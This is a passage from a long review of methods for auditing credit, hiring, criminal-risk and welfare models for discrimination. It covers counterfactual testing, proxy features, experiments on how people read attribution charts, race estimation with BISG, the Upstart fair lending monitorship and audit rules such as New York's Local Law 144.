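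Later research has focused on finding alternative models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has unequal effects, there are probably others that perform equally well and discriminate less. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that either finds such a model or certifies that none exists. The method can therefore show whether the lender could have done better, which attributions can't. Mostly lenders, not outside auditors, are in a position to run searches that involve retraining. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews, found that US lenders subject to fair lending laws have a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that is largely absent in other fields.

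### Changing one applicant's details

An auditor with black-box access can still change an applicant's details and query the model again. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposed doing this for every decision hiring software makes. The auditor resets the applicant's protected attributes, and any known proxies, to the values of the advantaged group and compares the two scores. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for human review. Checking 1,000 applicants takes 2,000 queries.

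Barach had no access to real hiring software, so he trained a logistic regression on the Adult census records, using high income to stand in for a successful application. He gave the model sex, race and an indicator for being over 40. The model selected 12.8% of the 14,653 people in the test data. Resetting the three attributes changed 8.0% of the decisions.

He then tested how well different measures pick out the changed decisions:

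| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The last measure, which Barach had used in an earlier version of the method, did worse than chance because it ignores the cut-off. Suppose applicants need 5 points. One woman has qualifications worth 6 points and loses 2 for being a woman, so she scores 4 and is rejected. She would succeed if the model treated her as a man, but sex accounts for only 2 of her 8 points of attribution, or 25%. Another woman has qualifications worth half a point and also loses 2. Sex accounts for 80% of her total, but she would be rejected either way. When few applicants succeed, those near the cut-off tend to have strong qualifications, so the protected share is small in the cases where sex can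 change the outcome.

The problem lies more with the ratio than with attributions in general. In a logistic regression, attributions of the log-odds measured against the same advantaged baseline add up exactly to the change in log-odds. An auditor could therefore find every changed decision by subtracting the protected attributes' attributions from the applicant's score and comparing the result with the cut-off.

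The change in score and the change in decision come from the same two queries, so the AUC of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would uncover 55% of the applicants whom the protected attributes had harmed, but an auditor who has made both queries for each applicant can already identify all of them.

The direction of the changes is also puzzling. Only 0.9% of all decisions changed from refusal to success, so about 7% changed from success to refusal. Giving everyone the advantaged group's values should hardly ever lower a score. Age may be part of the reason, since Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, although in census data they tend to earn more than younger people.

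Correcting all the flagged decisions raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths threshold. In a second test, on ProPublica's data on criminal defendants, the ratio for race rose only from 0.645 to 0.703. As in the lending study, acting on the suspect features left much of the disparity in place. Barach attributes the rest to features he had classed as merit, such as education and working hours.

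### Comparing an applicant with a counterpart

Changing only a person's recorded sex can produce a combination of features that no real person has. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic to address this problem. They explain a decision by finding a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. They then add background knowledge, meaning rules that all real applicants satisfy.

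Their example uses a simplified version of German credit data with ten yes/no features. In these data, no single woman is borrowing to buy a car. Among people borrowing for a car, being single is therefore a proxy for being male. In general, a feature is a proxy if, in some context, its value reveals the protected attribute when the context alone does not.

Yahya, a fictional male applicant, receives a good credit rating. The explanation is that he is older than the median applicant, is outside the most common savings band, took a short loan, wants a car and is single. Sex isn't part of the explanation, but only men can satisfy it, so Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination. Changing only his recorded sex would produce a single woman borrowing for a car, and under the background rule no such applicant exists. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two models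 can make identical decisions about all real people even though only one of them uses sex. A test that changes sex alone would flag one model and pass the other.

To judge whether Yahya's treatment was fair, Sonna and Grastien compare him with a female counterpart. She has the same age category, savings and loan length, but the features that depend on sex can differ. In the example, she is not single, and she also gets a good rating. They conclude that the decision is fair even though it relies on a proxy. They argue that a model may sometimes need a protected attribute or its proxies to treat equally able people alike, because the same ability can show up differently in the data for men and women.

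This conclusion depends on who counts as a counterpart. Sonna and Grastien assume a mapping that pairs each man's explanation with a woman's, but the data can't show that a single man and a woman who isn't single are equally creditworthy. The standard is also lenient, since a decision counts as fair if just one of its explanations has a suitable counterpart. Rules learned from a dataset can also be wrong, and another fictional applicant in the paper is a single woman borrowing for a car.

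Sonna and Grastien computed their explanations from the model's weights. With ten yes/no features, an auditor with black-box access could compute the same explanations by submitting all 1,024 possible applications. This would be infeasible for the credit models with 652 features, and the auditor would still need a defensible way to choose each applicant's counterpart.

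## Whether people can spot unfairness from an explanation

An attribution chart helps an audit only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. That is harder when the chart names a proxy than when it names a protected attribute such as gender directly, because the reader has to know what the proxy stands for. A bar labelled "Bryn Mawr College" means little to someone who doesn't know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the two situations in an experiment.

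### A lending model with a planted bias

The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a website for small loans. The records show who repaid on time but not the borrowers' gender, so the researchers assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a college from a list of similarly ranked liberal arts colleges, some of them women's colleges. They then trained two kinds of logistic regression on these data. One used gender directly, and the other used the college and gave lower scores to applicants from women's colleges.

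The 350 participants, recruited online, each judged ten applicants while seeing the model's prediction. The model always predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so its ratio of selection rates was 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers then told the participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule and had them judge ten more applicants. For half of the groups with the college model, this disclosure included a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. This made six conditions, with 45 to 69 people in each.

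Goyal and colleagues measured perceived fairness in two ways. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders, and they could tick unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the system. The researchers measured the fairness of each participant's decisions as the ratio of women's to men's selection rates.

The table gives the estimated effects. The "chart added" rows compare different people in the first round, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the disclosure. The middle two columns are in percentage points, and figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

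| Model uses | Change | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness | Women accepted | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Chart added | −0.89 | +33 | −13 | −0.13 |
| Gender | Bias disclosed, no chart | (−0.29) | (+10) | (+6) | (+0.09) |
| Gender | Bias disclosed, with chart | (−0.01) | (+7) | +8 | (+0.09) |
| College | Chart added | (+0.11) | (−3) | −7 | −0.10 |
| College | Bias disclosed, no chart | (−0.21) | (+4) | (+3) | (+0.04) |
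| College | Bias disclosed, with chart | −0.43 | (+3) | +7 | +0.10 |
| College | Bias and college associations disclosed, no chart | −0.42 | +16 | (+8) | (+0.06) |
| College | Bias and college associations disclosed, with chart | −0.66 | +22 | +10 | +0.16 |

The chart made people much more likely to notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the college. The fairness rating fell by 0.89 in the gender condition. In the college condition, the 95% interval for the change in the rating was −0.06 to +0.28, which excludes a fall of that size, so having too few participants can't explain the college result.

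With both models, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who didn't. Even those who had recognised the bias followed it more closely. Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened with the colleges. Without the chart, some judged a college by its reputation, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With the chart, some adopted the model's valuation and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good one. In every condition, though, the participants' decisions were closer to parity than the model's.

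The chart also raised the accuracy of people's decisions, by about 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the college model. This happened because women repaid less often than men in the data the researchers built, so participants who followed the biased model were right slightly more often. The experiment therefore contains the same conflict between demographic parity and merit that critics of parity complain about.

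### What to print beside a proxy

When participants with a chart of the college model learned about both the bias and the colleges' associations with gender, they rated the model less fair and their decisions moved closer to parity. Without the chart, the same information changed participants' opinion of the model but had no clear effect on their decisions.

It is less certain how much of this came from the list of associations. Participants who didn't get the list still read a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example, and their ratio rose by 0.10. The difference between 0.10 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The list had a clearer effect on people's reasons. The share who cited unfairness rose by 22 points with the list and by 3 points without it.

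An audit report that names a proxy should therefore print the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute next to it. Placement matters because some participants had trouble remembering which colleges were which once the list was off the screen. The auditor can calculate the correlation without further queries, since the sample already records each applicant's sex.

This advice applies to Lundberg's contributions too, although they already compare the groups. A contribution of −0.04 could come from heavy reliance on a feature that hardly differs between the sexes or from slight reliance on one that differs a lot. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell which.

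The disclosures did not eliminate unfair decisions and seem mostly to have undone the harm from the chart. People who had the chart and both disclosures had a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who had neither the chart nor the disclosures (95% interval −0.04 to +0.10). No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice may account for part of the change between rounds.

### Judging a model by the features on display

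Earlier experiments also found that people react strongly to a protected attribute when they can see it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to each rate the fairness of six predictions about whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. Two of the predictions would have been reversed by changing only the defendant's race.

The workers rated those two as less fair, and the difference was larger when the explanation described the individual case, for instance by stating that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white. Explanations of the whole model, such as a list of feature weights, revealed these cases less effectively and raised perceived fairness among people who already trusted machine learning. Dividing the parity gap among features also describes the whole model, so an auditor might add a few pairs of applications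 that differ only in the protected attribute.

A third of the workers considered it fair to use race in such predictions, or had no objection, and they did not rate the predictions lower when the explanation mentioned race. So two readers can understand a chart equally well and still disagree about whether it shows a problem. The statistical support for this finding is modest, because the advantage of the case-specific statement about race became significant only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for people's prior views.

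The clearest evidence that people judge a model by the features they see, regardless of its decisions, comes from *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022). In the study, 600 people decided whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. All three groups saw a model's recommendations, and for two of them LIME highlighted the words behind each recommendation. One of these groups had a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other had a model that used words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

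The two models gave identical recommendations for all 14 biographies, including six errors that matched stereotypes: three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors. But participants gave the model with job-related words an average fairness score of 3.53 out of 5 and the other model 2.54. They would presumably also have overrated the fairness of Begley and colleagues' retrained network, which stopped using sex but had almost the same parity gap as before.

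A model's owner could exploit this habit. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes asking experts which features they would want a model to use and which they would prohibit, then building an explanation that closely matches the model's decisions but leaves out the prohibited features. In the paper's example, the model used race and gender. An auditor should calculate attributions independently and not rely on the owner's chart.

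### Whether decisions become fairer

Goyal and colleagues' finding that explanations can make decisions less fair has a precedent in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023). In that study, 459 online workers acted as travel agents, bidding for rooms in New York on behalf of clients. A model predicted each host's asking price. Some participants saw each feature of the listing, including the host's race, coloured according to its Shapley value.

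One test used two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. The typical participant who didn't see the colours bid the same for both. Among those who did, the typical bid to the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 out of $200. The effect was statistically significant, though not strongly so (p = 0.032), and it combines results for a strongly biased model with results for one that gave race very little weight. When the participants later bid without the model, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups.

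Both research teams suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. Neither tested this directly, but it fits the comments that Goyal and colleagues collected. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Schoeffer and colleagues found the opposite effect when the highlighted words were about gender. Participants overrode the model more often, and the gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers fell from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. The results may conflict because the model with gendered words showed no other evidence, whereas the lending and rental charts also included features that seemed legitimate, such as loan size or number of beds, which gave people grounds to accept a biased prediction.

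Participants did not become better at recognising the model's mistakes. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups. People who saw gendered words labelled more women as professors, which reduced errors on women who were professors but increased errors on women who were not.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of each feature's contribution to the system's bias. For every participant, they calculated the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, and did the same for men and women. Both gaps were smallest when participants saw the chart.

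However, participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and random differences between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column shows the average gap that would result if people decided every case by tossing a coin:

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27 |
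| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 20 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14 |

The gaps by race are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce, so the improvement is not evidence that the charts worked. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their comprehension results are more useful. Even after watching a video about how to read the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time.

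### Professionals and data scientists

Nearly all these participants were lay people, and professionals might do better. In the largest study of professionals, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The staff followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment was about oversight in general, so it does not show whether an attribution chart would have helped.

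Data scientists know more about models, but they can misread Shapley values too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes research in which data scientists were observed and surveyed as they used tools such as SHAP. Many did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. One explained puzzling results to colleagues by saying that models use "a lot of complex math".

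Experience seems to help. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested 46 people on explanations from LIME or SHAP, and those with more years in machine learning interpreted SHAP's explanations better. But about three-quarters of all participants said the explanations didn't give them enough information to deal with a new case.

Trained researchers often mistake an attribution for a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) checked 181 business research papers for this mistake. In a parity audit, someone would make it by reading a large contribution from years in the job as evidence that people with short job histories are worse at repaying loans, when it shows only that the model scores them lower.

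The second round of Goyal and colleagues' experiment is the closest to an auditor's situation, because an auditor has measured the gap before looking at any chart. But an auditor has to identify the source of the gap rather than decide who gets a loan. Although the survey asked participants which feature might have led to bias between genders, the analysis uses only their fairness ratings and their reasons for disagreeing, so it gives no rate of correct answers. None of the other experiments tested professional auditors with a chart that divides a parity gap among features.

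## Audits of systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers ran the model on their own computers and knew each person's sex or race. An auditor of a system in use may face a limit on queries, have no record of race and depend on its owner for data.

### What the queries cost

Exact Shapley values for the bank's 1,000 applicants take about 102 million queries. At 1,000 queries a day, that is 280 years.

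An auditor who only wants each feature's contribution to the gap can avoid nearly all of these queries by using one random background person per applicant, which takes 11,000 queries, or 11 days. This shortcut causes a modest loss of precision. In the earlier linear model, where income contributed −0.10 to the gap in average score, exact attributions gave a 95% interval of about −0.12 to −0.08. The shortcut would widen it to about −0.13 to −0.07.

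The inspector needs more accurate attributions for each applicant. In the one-feature example, errors from the shortcut lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.68. Averaging over ten random pairs per applicant would raise it to 0.75, but for a model with ten features this would take 110,000 queries, or nearly four months.

An auditor with 1,000 queries in total has to choose between measuring the gap in approval rates and explaining it. One query for each of 1,000 applicants measures the gap to within about 6 percentage points. The shortcut would cover only 90 applicants, and the interval for income's contribution would run from about −0.19 to −0.01. Measuring the gap is the better use of the queries, since there is little point in explaining a gap before establishing that it exists.

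Auditors who examine the same model can get more accurate results from the same number of queries by sharing answers. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) simulated auditors who each had a fixed number of queries and studied a different protected attribute, such as gender or marital status. When two auditors pooled their answers, the average error in their estimates of the parity gap fell by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling a sample normally cuts the error by 29%. The gain was smaller here probably because each auditor divided its own queries equally between the two groups it was comparing, while the queries borrowed from the other auditor followed the population's mix of those groups.

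Planning the queries together was no better than sharing the answers afterwards, and with more auditors it could be worse. Joint planning spread the queries evenly over every combination of attributes. Five yes/no attributes give 32 combinations, many of them rare, so the largest groups got too few queries. On US census data, the error started to rise again when a fifth auditor joined. The researchers used recorded outcomes from public datasets in place of a model's answers, so they did not test the method on a live system.

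De Vos and colleagues studied only parity gaps, but sharing should save even more queries when auditors compute attributions. An applicant's attributions depend on the model and the background data but not on the protected attribute, so once one auditor has computed them, others can average them by sex, race or age without sending another query.

### When the auditor has to guess people's race

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Let $a_k$ be the share of people with a certain surname who belong to racial group $k$, and let $b_k$ be the share of that group's members who live in a certain area. For someone with that surname in that area, the estimated probability of belonging to group $k$ is

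$$\frac{a_k\,b_k}{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots}$$

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain area. If a person has that surname and lives in that area, the estimated probability that they are Black is 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or two-thirds.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) checked such estimates against self-reported race, using records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The study gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. It then estimated each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned everyone to the most probable group.

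The software labelled 65% of the Black voters correctly and 32% as white. The study reports an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

Errors like these mix the groups together and usually shrink the difference between them. Among Black and white voters, 77% of those labelled Black were Black, as were 11% of those labelled white. Suppose a lender approves 45% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, and an auditor labels the applicants with the same error rates. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the auditor would see approval rates of about 44% and 38%. The gap would be 6 points instead of 9, and the ratio would be 0.86 instead of 0.80, well above the four-fifths threshold.

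In practice, the errors may be related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating what mixing alone would do to the difference in monthly premiums. These are the amounts, in dollars, by which each group's average premium exceeded that of white voters:

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
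| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the measured difference for Black voters by about a third. The estimated labels instead made it 29% too large, because both the labels and the premiums depend partly on address. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled "Black" and also pays that area's higher premium. For every 100 Black residents a zip code had beyond the average share, the software labelled about 22 more people Black than expected from its usual error. After adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference for Black voters was still 31% too large.

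The study's design probably exaggerates this effect. Premiums in the study vary only by zip code, age and sex, whereas a lender's decisions also depend on each person's finances. Someone auditing a lender therefore can't assume the error will be the same size, or even in the same direction.

#### Attributions for estimated groups

If the labelling errors are unrelated to the features, every feature's contribution to the gap shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. But errors related to addresses can change it.

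Suppose half the applicants live in the north of a city, where 80% are Black and 20% are white, and half live in the south, where the shares are reversed. A model takes 0.10 off the score of everyone in the north. It also penalises late payments, which lower Black applicants' scores by 0.06 more than white applicants' on average, wherever they live. The auditor has only addresses, so everyone in the north counts as Black and everyone in the south as white:

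| Feature | Contribution with true race | Contribution with estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Area | −0.060 | −0.100 |
| Late payments | −0.060 | −0.036 |
| Total | −0.120 | −0.136 |

The two features contribute equally to the true gap, but the auditor would attribute almost three-quarters of it to area. Adding up the contributions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they sum to the gap the auditor measured, which is wrong. Surnames make real estimates less extreme, but the error is in the same direction. An inspector would be even more vulnerable. Because the auditor used area to create the labels, the inspector could separate the two labelled groups perfectly from the attribution of area alone.

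An auditor who has to estimate race should be especially cautious about attributing a gap to zip codes or closely related features. Xin and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold people's real demographic data and run the comparison. They also point to methods that report the whole range of gaps compatible with the estimates. Computing the same kind of range for each feature's contribution would show whether the ranking of features holds across it.

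### A lender that misjudged risk

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a working lender, starting from loan profits instead of approval rates. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement. They reasoned that if the software had judged risk correctly, interest rates would have offset defaults and loans to each group would have earned about the same return.

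Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable terms relative to their actual risk.

Coots and colleagues tested two innocent explanations. The first was that the lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. The second was that Black borrowers and men might be better at shopping around for cheap loans. But the same differences remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

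They then checked calibration, or whether predicted default rates match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. The platform's own prices supported this finding, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and gender to the researchers' model corrected the errors, although its AUC for predicting default rose only from 0.665 to 0.667.

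Coots and colleagues had all the model's inputs but did not rank them. A ranking would not have revealed the miscalibration, which is the difference between predictions and outcomes, because attributions only divide a prediction among the inputs. Attributions also can't identify information missing from the inputs, which may be the cause of the miscalibration. The researchers could not establish the exact cause, but they suggest, as one possibility, that borrowers with the same finances differ in whether family and friends can help them through a bad month.

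Their remedy could also conflict with demographic parity. Under the corrected model, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1 point for other racial groups. If Black applicants already had the lowest approval rate, the parity gap would widen. The remedy is also illegal, because US lenders may not use race or gender to set terms.

The race and gender labels in this audit were also estimated from names and addresses, so the true differences in returns may be larger. The profit test excludes people who never got a loan, so a lender that turned away qualified minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly would pass.

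### Three years inside Upstart's model

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses applicants' education as well as their credit records in its model. In December 2020, it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let a law firm examine the model. The groups worried that the education data put communities of colour at a disadvantage.

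In the second of its four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Relman Colfax found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The firm used 90% as its threshold for investigating further, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The public version of the report doesn't give the exact ratio.

To look for proxies, the firm and its consultants trained classifiers to predict borrowers' race from the model's inputs, then ranked the inputs by how much each one helped. This method resembles the inspector, but uses raw inputs instead of attributions. They scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of a group's members and mislabels fewer other people as members. The best classifier scored 0.495, compared with 0.434 for guessing from the racial mix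 alone, and no single input helped much more than the others.

Relman Colfax warned that many inputs were nearly identical, so a ranking could single one out while its near-copies mattered just as much. The team therefore merged the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and dropped those that added little. They had to remove about 200 more before their guesses were no better than guessing from the racial mix. This suggests a weak signal spread over many inputs, which may explain how a model with no obvious proxy can still have an approval gap. The firm also warned that inputs, like the two coin flips in the earlier example, could interact inside the model to form a proxy that tests of single inputs would miss.

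The results for age were different. In Relman Colfax's third report (2022), the classifiers' F1 score for identifying borrowers aged 62 or over rose from 0.062 without the inputs to 0.557 with them. The team then retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs most closely related to age. Removing those inputs had a small but statistically significant effect on performance in at least one of the two groups, so they were more than a stand-in for age. This test is useful because attributions can't distinguish an input that predicts repayment from one that merely identifies a group, but it requires the owner's help to retrain the model.

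The monitors then searched for a less discriminatory alternative by trying many combinations of inputs and training settings. As in the FinRegLab trial, they did not rely on removing the highest-ranked features. They focused on two candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Increase in prediction error (Upstart's scale) | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
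| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax considered an increase in error of up to 10 points within the normal uncertainty of the existing model's performance, and would probably have recommended Model 2. Upstart replaced the model under study before the analysis was finished.

Relman Colfax's final report (2024) describes an impasse. Upstart had adopted most of the firm's recommendations, including the 90% threshold, but it would not accept a fairer model that measured as less accurate, even if the difference was within the range of uncertainty. The firm replied that lenders who insist on equal accuracy may rarely or never adopt a fairer model. The monitors had identified a way to narrow the gap they found, although they had not found a feature that explained it.

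### Welfare, child protection and student grants

Public agencies also use risk scores, but independent audits of them are uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions in a public employment system, reports that evidence on how such systems behave in practice is limited.

Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the model, its code and its training data, which gave them far more than black-box access. They rebuilt the system, ran it and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. *rotterdam risk scores*, a web page about the system, identifies language skill as a possible proxy for ethnicity. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results. It later told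 Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

In a Latin American country, auditors examined a national model that scored children's risk of needing protection. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children (1.0) than for other children (0.78). Because indigenous status was not an input, its interventional attribution would have been zero. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

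Some systems are simple enough that they need no post-hoc explanation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the full formula that a Dutch agency used to select students for checks on misuse of grants. The formula adds two risk factors, based on the student's age and distance from the parents' home, and multiplies the sum by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels and 1.0 for professional higher education. A student with a sum of 70 therefore scores 84, 77 or 70, depending on education level, and only the score of 84 falls into the "very high risk" category, which starts at 80. The effect of education is clear from the formula, but identifying the groups it affected requires data on the students.

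### What audit rules ask for

Audit rules mostly require auditors to measure differences between groups, not explain them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor reports either each group's selection rate or the share of the group that scores above the median, and compares it with the highest group's rate. The groups are based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor doesn't have to say which inputs produce a difference.

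Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers go a little further. According to Xin and colleagues, the rules call for comparing prices after adjusting for approved factors such as age and gender. This adjustment removes some possible causes of a price difference, but it doesn't show how much each of the model's inputs contributes to the difference that remains. The draft also allows race to be estimated, which has the problems already described.

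The most specific requirement applied only to Upstart. In 2020, the CFPB required the company to test its "model and/or variables or groups of variables" regularly for adverse impact, as a condition of a letter that gave it some regulatory assurance. The "and/or" would have let Upstart test only the model as a whole. If a regulator did require companies to identify the causes of a disparity, it could not accept explanations alone as proof of fairness, because an uncooperative model owner can manipulate them to hide discrimination.
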